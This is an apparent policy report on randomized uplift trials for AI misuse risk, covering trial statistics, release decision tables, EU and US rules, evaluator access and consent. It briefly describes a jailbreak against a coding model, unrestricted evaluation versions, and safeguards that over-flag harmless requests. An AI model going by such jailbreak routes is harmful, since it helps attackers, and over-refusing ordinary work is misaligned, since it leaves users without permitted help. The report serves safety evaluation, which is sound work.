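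*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests using equivalence tests when the hypothesis is that there is little or no effect. It also recommends that researchers state in the abstract whether a trial was designed to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or was exploratory. This information would help readers of developers' safety reports, who often can't tell whether a trial was meant to find uplift or rule it out.

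### Looking more than once

During a staged rollout, a developer can examine the evidence several times, and each time brings another chance of a false alarm. The table shows the chance of at least one "significant" result when AI has no effect and each test uses the 5% level.

| Number of tests | One trial, checked as data accumulate | A separate trial at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
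| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |

The figures in the middle column are lower because each check reuses the earlier participants, so the results tend to agree. To keep the overall rate at 5% with five equally spaced checks of one trial, researchers would have to require a p-value below about 0.016 each time.

Repeating trials is worse when a test is meant to clear a model. Suppose a model's true uplift is exactly at the limit, and so has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a non-inferiority test. A developer that keeps running new trials until one passes has a 19% chance of clearing the model within four attempts. Developers should therefore publish every attempt and correct for the number of attempts whenever a pass would widen access.

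### False alarms and missed dangers

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends its strict 0.005 level for new claims partly because researchers can analyse data in many ways, which can make noise look like a finding. It allows a looser standard for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

At the stricter level, a trial with 76 people per arm has about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%, down from 80%.

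In a hypothetical example, developers test 100 models in trials of this size. Twenty of the models actually raise success from 5% to 20%, and the other 80 have no effect.

| Significance level | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |

The stricter 0.005 level avoids about two false alarms but misses six additional dangerous models, so it is worth adopting only if a false alarm is more than three times as harmful as a missed danger. For a tool that might help people make weapons, the missed danger is far more likely to be the more harmful error, and a cautious regulator would be right to reject the 0.005 level as a condition for acting. A larger trial would reduce both kinds of error, but a developer with a fixed number of participants can reduce one only by accepting more of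 the other.

### A pilot that rejected significance tests

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory object to formal tests altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes their pilot with ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a biology lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five to use only the internet.

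The task took about three days. Participants had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them, and get them to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Everyone had two attempts, and an expert helped people who were stuck.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
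| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this much better on the first attempt about one time in four. The expert help also makes it hard to say what either group could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that statistical power and hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would instead split a task into independent segments and record the number and type of mistakes in each. They argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from these studies.

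Their observations show the value of this approach. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, a safeguard that nobody would think of from a success rate. (It would also inconvenience a great many students.)

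But a developer has to decide whether to open a model to the public, and a rich description can't be used to judge how confident the developer should be in that decision. A test is better for deciding whether the model needs a safeguard, though description is better for choosing which one to build. A trial can provide both if the researchers record each step and choose one main outcome in advance.

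The pilot was too small to meet the 0.005 standard. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.008.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, a minimum sample size of one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a recent failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. Such rare successes matter because persistent attackers can exploit them. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing even one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

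### From uplift to risk

A trial measures how many more people succeed at a task, whereas a release decision depends on how much more harm is likely. A simple model connects the two:

extra attacks per year = people who try × uplift × chance that success at the task leads to an attack

Suppose 50 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, a model raises their success rate at the laboratory work by 6 percentage points, and one success in 100 leads to an attack. The model then adds 50 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.03 attacks a year, or one every 33 years. If 500 people try, it adds about one every three years. The trial measures only the 6-point increase. The number of people who try and the share of successes that lead to an attack have to come from intelligence, history or judgement.

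The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for that judgement in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, respondents predicted them and estimated the risk that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, whether deliberately or through a laboratory accident. A major outbreak was one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

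| Situation | Median estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Before learning the trial's results | 0.3% |
| After learning them | 0.2% |
| If a repeat trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| If half of the participants in a repeat trial succeeded | 1.3% |

The respondents evidently saw the trial as relevant to real danger, but they didn't think the risk would rise in proportion to the uplift. A fivefold uplift roughly doubled their estimate of the annual risk of an outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even that increase would mean an average of 400 more deaths a year if each outbreak killed 100,000 people.

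Developers should not treat these figures as the risk of releasing a particular model. Respondents may have taken a high success rate as a sign that AI in general had become more dangerous, and one company holding back its product would not change that. The middle half of their initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, while the two ends of the trial's interval for the risk ratio differ by a factor of 11. Opinion about the background risk was therefore initially a much larger source of uncertainty than the trial, though the range of estimates narrowed considerably once respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

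Expertise in virology didn't make people better at predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed, the median superforecaster expected 16%, and the actual figure was 5%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but a developer would be unwise to rely on virologists alone for forecasts.

A similar survey before each trial would cost little. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers should ask specialists and decision-makers in advance how well a task represents the real outcome. If the survey also recorded what each possible result would imply, the developer would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

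### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Amazon has published a rule for deciding when a model gives "material" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) requires the uplift to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Before a release, they tested the rule by asking people with limited scientific training to plan attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with only internet search, then revised its plans with the model the next day. A second group had only search, and a third had the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

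The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making people's plans materially better than they would be with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues report that the findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment.

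Developers who use the rule to clear a model could clear a dangerous one. The rule requires statistical significance, so a trial that is too small will tend to find no material uplift even when the model provides it. The test of revised plans also had no group that spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement may have come partly from the extra time.

### A decision table for one trial

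In the protocol for the hypothetical trial, where participants try to break into a practice network, the developer still has to fill in the row stating which results would change access. Vetted partners already have the model, and the developer is deciding whether to open it to the public with its current safeguards. The trial gives the new model to 120 people and existing public models to another 120.

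In the table below, the developer accepts an increase in the success rate of less than 10 percentage points over the public models. If the first result is unclear, it may recruit a second batch of the same size. Because it may then analyze the data twice, it uses a 94% confidence interval instead of a 90% one, which keeps the chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true increase is 10 points to about 5%. In each example, 14 of the 120 people with public models succeed.

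| Result | Example: successes with the new model | Interval for the uplift | Access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 10 points | 15 of 120 | −7 to 9 points | Widen to the public | Keep the current ones |
| The interval includes zero and reaches 10 points or more | 22 of 120 | −2 to 15 points | Hold, and recruit the second batch | Start preparing stronger ones |
| The interval is above zero and includes 10 points | 30 of 120 | 4 to 23 points | Hold | Strengthen them and run a new trial |
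| The whole interval is above 10 points | 42 of 120 | 13 to 33 points | Narrow to partners who need the model for defence | Strengthen them for partners too |
| The model breaks in alone in at least three of ten runs | Any | Any | Hold, or narrow if the row above applies | Strengthen them and test the model alone again |

The result in the second row shows no significant uplift, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe to release. Eight more people succeeded with the new model. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with an uplift of 15 points. If the result is still in this row after the second batch, the developer continues to hold access.

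Stronger safeguards must also let legitimate users work. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested whether safeguards for biology assistants interfered with no more than 20% of harmless requests, a limit set in advance. Two of six configurations passed at first. On 104 new pairs of requests, the safeguards still intervened more often on the risky requests, but they interfered with more than 20% of the harmless ones. The developer in the example should also set a limit in advance, probably below 20%, and test the safeguards against it on requests it did not use to tune them.

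The statistics in the table are routine, but several of its entries are value judgements:

- **The limit.** Ten points means that up to ten more people in every 100 who try could break in. That may be tolerable for a practice network that resembles a small business, but not for one that resembles a hospital.
- **The default.** An unclear result keeps the public waiting. A developer could instead release unless the trial proves harm, as it reasonably might with a writing assistant.
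- **The balance of errors.** A model that adds nothing has about a 70% chance of passing with the first batch and at least a 93% chance by the second. The developer accepts some needless delay to keep false clearances rare.
- **The comparison.** The table limits only the uplift over public models. To catch a gradual rise in the total, the developer would also need a limit on uplift over internet search.

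A safety margin would make the table more cautious. If the developer expects users to become more skilled or some of them to defeat the safeguards, it could require the whole interval to be below 7 points instead of 10. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers often omit such margins. They also find that some developers treat thresholds as tripwires that stop a release, while others treat them as steps that call for stronger safeguards. The table uses thresholds in both ways.

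The developer should publish the table before the trial and explain any later departure from it. New evidence, such as an attack by someone using a similar model, may justify a departure. But a company with a launch date will be tempted to find reasons for one, and outsiders can judge those reasons only if they know the original rule. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the aircraft manufacturers.

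## Do laws and official standards require uplift studies before release?

As of December 2026, the main European and American rules don't require uplift studies before release and let developers choose how to test their models. The EU's code of practice and a draft American guideline list uplift studies as one of several methods. US state laws mainly cover what developers publish, and an executive order gives the government time to run its own tests. The US government has also forced a company to withdraw models after release, and the evidence that became public included no human study.

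### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The only method it specifies is adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They may also show compliance in other appropriate ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

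Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to its measures. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit the model and the risk. It lists example methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, joined by "and/or". Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces a required minimum. This list begins with "Examples" instead, so a company can leave out uplift studies and still comply.

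Staged access has the same status. Measure 5.1 lists it as an example of a safety measure, with options such as starting with vetted users or holding back the model's weights at first. However, Measure 4.2 allows a company to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. A company may therefore have to narrow access even though it was not required to plan a staged rollout.

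The code could still lead developers to run uplift studies. It defines the risk from chemical and biological weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which depends on what people can do with a model. It also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. The EU's AI Office could argue that the forefront now includes controlled trials for biological risks. A developer could reply that the code accepts less advanced methods if they conclusively rule out a risk. The developer has the better argument as long as its other evidence is strong, but few tests rule out a risk conclusively.

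If a developer chooses to run a trial, the code requires it to have internal and external validity. The code suggests demonstrating internal validity through large enough samples, statistical power and blinded grading. A trial with three people in its control arm, like Anthropic's chemical weapons trial, would be hard to defend under that standard as the main evidence for a release.

A company also does not have to bring in outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different danger. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model can therefore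 qualify even if nobody has run a human trial of either model.

The code gives companies time to run long trials. Companies must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if new evidence undermines the case for release. A laboratory trial twice a year, as Righetti proposes, would match that schedule. Companies must also choose points at which to run lighter tests, and the code suggests changes in user access as one possible trigger. Companies can automate those tests, so moving from vetted partners to the public does not by itself require a human study.

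### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more enthusiastic about uplift studies, but its guidance is voluntary. The guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), is a second draft. NIST invited comments on it until 15 March 2025, according to its notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

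For many tasks, nobody can cleanly separate the person's contribution from the AI's. For such tasks, the draft calls testing the two together "the only way to obtain a directly meaningful indicator of performance". It recommends that developers start with cheap tests and move to more expensive, precise ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. This saves money on weak models, which will fail even easy tests. The draft concedes that leading models often match human experts on tasks simpler than real misuse, so their developers would often reach the expensive stage.

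The draft divides uplift studies of chemical and biological risk into three types:

- **Task studies** cover work on a computer or the web.
- **End-to-end studies** cover every step from idea to release of a weapon, without physical work.
- **Laboratory studies** include the physical work, and are the most thorough and most expensive.

Its design advice overlaps with the guidance from researchers but focuses more on exceptional participants, because a few people who do very well with AI may pose a serious risk even if the average gain is modest. It also recommends making laboratory studies long enough for several attempts, because people tend to improve a lot after their first failures.

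As one shortcut, the draft suggests that a developer could compare its model with one that researchers have already tested in a laboratory. In its example, the tested model gave "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and the developer concludes that its own model poses a manageable risk because it scores significantly lower on questions about laboratory work. This comparison needs care, because a model can be less helpful than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. It is more convincing when the tested model gave little uplift.

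NIST also lists staged release as a possible safeguard, such as starting with a limited audience or offering the model through an API before publishing its weights. The draft doesn't make any step of the release depend on the results of an uplift study. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the institute to add studies of how well safeguards work, for example uplift studies in which each group uses a version of the model with a different level of protection.

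### State laws depend on what developers promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, and must report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

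None of these duties requires a developer to run a human trial. SB 53 requires developers to provide a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and a trial can be part of the evidence for those assessments. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form without such a model. Applying that exclusion requires comparing the model's information with what people could find elsewhere. A trial with an internet-only control arm provides that comparison, but developers can make it in other ways.

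If a large developer's framework promises an uplift trial before each public release, the developer has to run it, because SB 53 allows fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Audits have a similar weakness, since an auditor may be able to confirm that a promised trial took place but can't provide results if nobody ran one.

### Thirty days for the government

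Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified benchmarks of their cyber abilities. The order does not mention human trials and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it sets up much of what is needed to review models before release.

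The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". The window therefore comes between internal use and vetted access, and public release may be much later. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

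| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| Access that some in the industry wanted | 14 |
| Testing time the EU code considers appropriate for most methods | At least 20 working days, or about 28 in all |
| Access under the signed order | Up to 30 |
| Participants' work in Active Site's laboratory trial | 56 |
| Access under the May draft | Up to 90 |
| Active Site's whole project | More than 365 |

A trial like Active Site's could not finish in 30 days even if participants started on the first day. The 90-day window would have left 34 days for analysis. A trial with a one-day task could fit into 30 days with enough preparation.

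The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. A longer trial could start on the first day and finish during vetted access.

The government followed the order with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Neither deadline concerns a particular kind of test, but the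 standards could still specify when a company needs evidence from studies with people.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

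Most of the public technical evidence came from Anthropic. In its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic believed the government had relied on a report by Amazon researchers, which the company had also reviewed.

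Anthropic (2026) later tried the report's tasks on other models. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is an argument about uplift, since a jailbreak adds little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the company didn't test people using the models, so its results don't show whether an attacker would have worked faster or found more flaws with an unlocked Fable 5.

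The government's public explanations were mainly about procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was needed (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the end of the controls to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Outsiders had little information against which to check the account of a company with a large commercial interest in the outcome.

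The government restored access in steps, letting selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extremely strong. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance. A trial with programmers could have measured how much the new safeguard reduced useful uplift.

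The controls lasted only 18 days, but a platform trial already running on short cyber tasks might have produced results in time. One arm could have used Fable 5 with the jailbreak, and another could have used a rival model that was already public.

OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lawfare considers this licensing in practice, as its title suggests. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard to tell whether the framework includes human studies.

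Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. That process would also need to specify what evidence justifies narrowing access and how quickly the government must produce it.

### Should developers choose the method?

Flexibility has advantages while the science is new. If a law in 2025 had required trials of people using chatbots, developers might still have been running them after agents had made the results obsolete. A full laboratory trial is also expensive, and for a weak model, developers would probably learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from a benchmark. A legal requirement might even make matters worse if companies met it with trials too small to detect a danger.

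The main objection to letting companies choose their own tests is that they benefit from reassuring results. A company can rely on benchmarks and expert ratings without learning whether people do better with its model. A company that waits for a trial may also lose customers to one that doesn't, a disadvantage that a requirement for all companies would remove.

Requiring a trial for every model would be excessive, but giving developers complete freedom over whether to run one is hard to justify when a release depends on a claim about people, such as "this model does not help novices make weapons". Regulators could require a developer that makes such a claim to support it with a controlled trial or explain publicly why other evidence is enough. The EU code already requires companies to record why they chose the methods they rely on and to show that record to the AI Office on request, but does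 not require them to publish it.

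## Who can run the studies, and on what terms?

A developer can start a trial of its own unreleased model whenever it likes, but outsiders have less reason to trust the result than if anyone else had run the trial. Anyone else needs the developer's permission to run one. Outside evaluators often get a week or less with a model before release, and some have had to let the developer approve what they publish.

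### Four arrangements

| Who runs the study | Access to unreleased models and fixed snapshots | Speed | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Full, from the first usable version | Fastest, with no contract to negotiate | Lowest | Complete, but it can also stay silent |
| A paid contractor | Whatever the client supplies | Fast, if staff and a laboratory are ready | Limited by the hope of further work | Depends on the client |
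| An independent research group | Public models, or early versions by agreement | Slower to set up | Higher, though it may rely on developers for access or money | Free for public models, negotiated for others |
| A government institute | Early versions, usually by voluntary agreement | Depends on when the developer grants access | No products to sell, but subject to political pressure | Depends on the agreement and on secrecy rules |

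A developer that runs a study alone can start before it releases the model. Anthropic, for example, was able to give biologists an early snapshot of Mythos Preview before it released the model to partners. But developers' reports often contain too little detail for anyone to check the results. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, eight came from AI companies. Four of those eight don't give the number of participants, and only one of the nine, by OpenAI, made its data available. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

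Three of the 16 studies that the experts discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. The researchers contacted industry several times, but only one expert from an AI company took part, probably because of limits on what company staff may disclose. The published trials may not be typical, but outsiders don't know what the three private studies found, so this doesn't prove that companies hide bad news.

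Paid contractors suit a developer that has no laboratory. Signature Science (2026), for example, designs laboratory tests of how much AI models help with biological and chemical work. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). This policy removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but a contractor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

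**An independent research group** can run the studies. METR's arrangements with developers are among the best documented, although its evaluations for them mostly test models and company safety claims rather than people. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the group takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and free usage from companies.

METR still depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four companies, METR admits that good working relationships with them affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to its conclusions. However, private access has not stopped METR from disagreeing with a developer. METR (2026) publicly criticised a section of an Anthropic risk report,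 finding that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because the section relied on a small staff survey.

Government institutes have official standing, but it has not gotten them more time for testing. According to miclchen's compilation, the American institute had one week to test Claude Opus 4.6, while the UK institute had eight days for Opus 4.5 and then three working days for Opus 4.6. Several companies give outside evaluators early access, which Apollo Research (2026) describes as voluntary.

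The EU can compel developers to give access to their models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the draft included access to model weights and every level of access that a company's own employees have. The Commission's power is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so researchers can't rely on it for a routine trial before each release. The Commission could, however, allow appointed experts to run a trial if a developer's own evidence looked weak.

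For decisions about catastrophic misuse, the most credible arrangement would be for a government institute to commission the trial and hold the sensitive details, an independent group to run it, and the developer to supply the model. RAND's cyberattack trial for the UK institute came close to this, but it used models that were already public.

### How much access a trial needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests. The longest recent access period in miclchen's list is METR's for GPT-5, which began on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. A trial with a one-day task could be run in four weeks, but not in one week.

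Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three depths:

- **Black-box:** evaluators send requests and see the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** they also see some of the model's internal workings, or can train it further on their own data.
- **White-box:** they have full access to those workings and more control over training.

An uplift study usually needs only black-box access, since its participants use the model through a chat window or an agent. The main exception is a trial before the release of downloadable weights, in which specialists need to train the model further. Black-box access can include a version that doesn't refuse requests, with safety classifiers switched off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. More time and a stable version would help most uplift studies more than deeper access would.

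Developers have good reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack, and a trial may give such a model to 100 strangers rather than a handful of professional testers. Test environments can also fail. OpenAI reports that a misconfigured one let its models reach the public internet, and the company planned to review its independent partners' environments as well as its own. Supervised rooms, temporary accounts and activity logs would reduce these risks but would take up the developer's staff time.

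### What a contract should settle

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must approve each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public by the planned publication date. This could seriously hinder an uplift study, because a version without refusals may never become public. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

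METR worked under similar terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR's conclusions did not change. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR had better terms a few months earlier, in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could veto the public report, and each saw a draft a week before the planned publication date. However, companies could remove non-public information about themselves. Until a company had approved what METR could disclose, it could also leave without any announcement, for example because it expected an embarrassing result.

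A contract for an uplift study should cover at least the following:

| Term | What the parties would agree | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Stable version | One snapshot for the whole trial, including its hidden instructions, tools and filters, and a list of differences from the release version | Participants use different products, or the public gets a product that nobody tested |
| Logs | Researchers keep the prompts, outputs, settings and version numbers | Nobody can check the study after the developer retires the model |
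| Safeguards | Which ones are on, and notice before any change | A new filter looks like a fall in the model's ability |
| Timing | A start date, a minimum period of access, and how long the release will wait for the result | The result arrives after the decision |
| Publication | A deadline for the developer to flag secrets, no veto over conclusions, and an outside body to settle disputes | The developer delays or blocks an unwelcome finding |
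| Early exit | Payment for work done, and the right to disclose that the study stopped | A study disappears without explanation |

A stable version is hard to guarantee because a model may change significantly during the 20 working days before its release, as Charnock and colleagues point out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. With both, outside researchers could test how much the model had changed.

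Logs are important because outsiders can't inspect a closed model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that repeating a study of such a model depends on prompts, logs and other records of how the system ran. The researchers should hold these records themselves, because a developer that could read participants' chats during the trial might be tempted to adjust the model.

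Few outside groups can insist on all six terms. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can secure publication rights, but the researchers caution that this depends on the balance of power between the developer and the evaluator. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can choose a less demanding evaluator. Standard terms agreed by several institutes and research groups would make that harder.

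### Consent in a laboratory and in a product

Volunteers in a laboratory trial have well-established protections. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that an ethics board approved the protocol for Active Site's trial, and that all participants gave written consent and completed safety training. They could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent.

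Users of a product may have none of this. Nathaniel Lubin and Ravi Iyer, who have both worked on product experiments, think most long-term users of large online platforms have probably been in such experiments, perhaps without knowing it (*How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results*, 2023). The company's only permission to run them may be the users' acceptance of its terms of service.

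There is a reasonable case for running some rollout experiments without asking each user. A company can give a new feature to everyone without their consent, so it seems odd to require consent to give it to a random half first. If supply is limited, a lottery is also a fair way to decide who gets access. And asking for consent can distort the result, because people who agree may be keener on AI than those who refuse.

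The opposing argument is that an experiment uses people to produce knowledge, often for the company's benefit, and that accepting terms few people read is not informed consent. Facebook faced this objection in 2014 after researchers reported altering the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. The researchers had treated acceptance of the company's data policy as consent, and the journal that published the study later expressed concern about this. Employees are in an even weaker position because their employer may agree to a rollout on their behalf and then see how each of them performed.

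Which argument prevails should depend on the stakes. If a study only varies the order in which people receive a writing assistant, a clear notice and a way to keep one's data out of the study are probably enough. Individual consent and ethics review are appropriate when the product could affect someone's health, education or job. Experiments that randomly weaken safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks should not take place on a live product, because the possible victims can't consent.

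Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act require informed consent for some tests in real-world conditions, but they apply to few rollouts of general-purpose products. They cover AI systems on the Act's high-risk list, such as tools for selecting job applicants or grading students, when the developer tests them before putting them on the market. The developer must explain the test to participants and let them leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would prevent the test.

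These rules usually do not cover ordinary chatbots or coding assistants, laboratory studies, or experiments on products already on sale, though data protection law may still apply. Randomising access to a tool that ranks job applicants may therefore require the applicants' consent, but these rules do not require it for a tool that writes their applications.

### Withholding something useful

A control group has to go without a product that may help its members. Medical researchers justify this with equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about whether a treatment works better than the alternative. New AI products often meet that standard. METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, so they worked faster in the control condition.

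The justification for withholding a tool from a control group weakens as evidence of its benefit builds up, and it is weakest where errors are serious. In Penda Health's rollout in Nairobi, the software recorded warnings about patients in the control group but did not show them to clinicians. Before the trial, nobody knew whether those warnings would improve care, and showing them would have ended the comparison. But if some had clearly pointed to life-threatening mistakes, continuing to hide them would have been hard to defend. A trial like this needs an independent person who can see the results early and stop it.

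In lower-stakes settings, it is usually fair to give the control group access after a short wait. Employers should agree not to use the trial's results in decisions about pay or promotion, since the control group didn't choose to work without the product. Where AI is already part of people's work, the control group can keep the previous version.

### Publishing a trial without helping attackers

Ethics boards mainly protect participants. Under American federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A trial of harmful uplift therefore needs a second kind of review. A full report might show an attacker which steps AI makes easier and which prompts work best. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless substitute tasks, partly for ethical reasons, but even these can reveal methods useful to an attacker.

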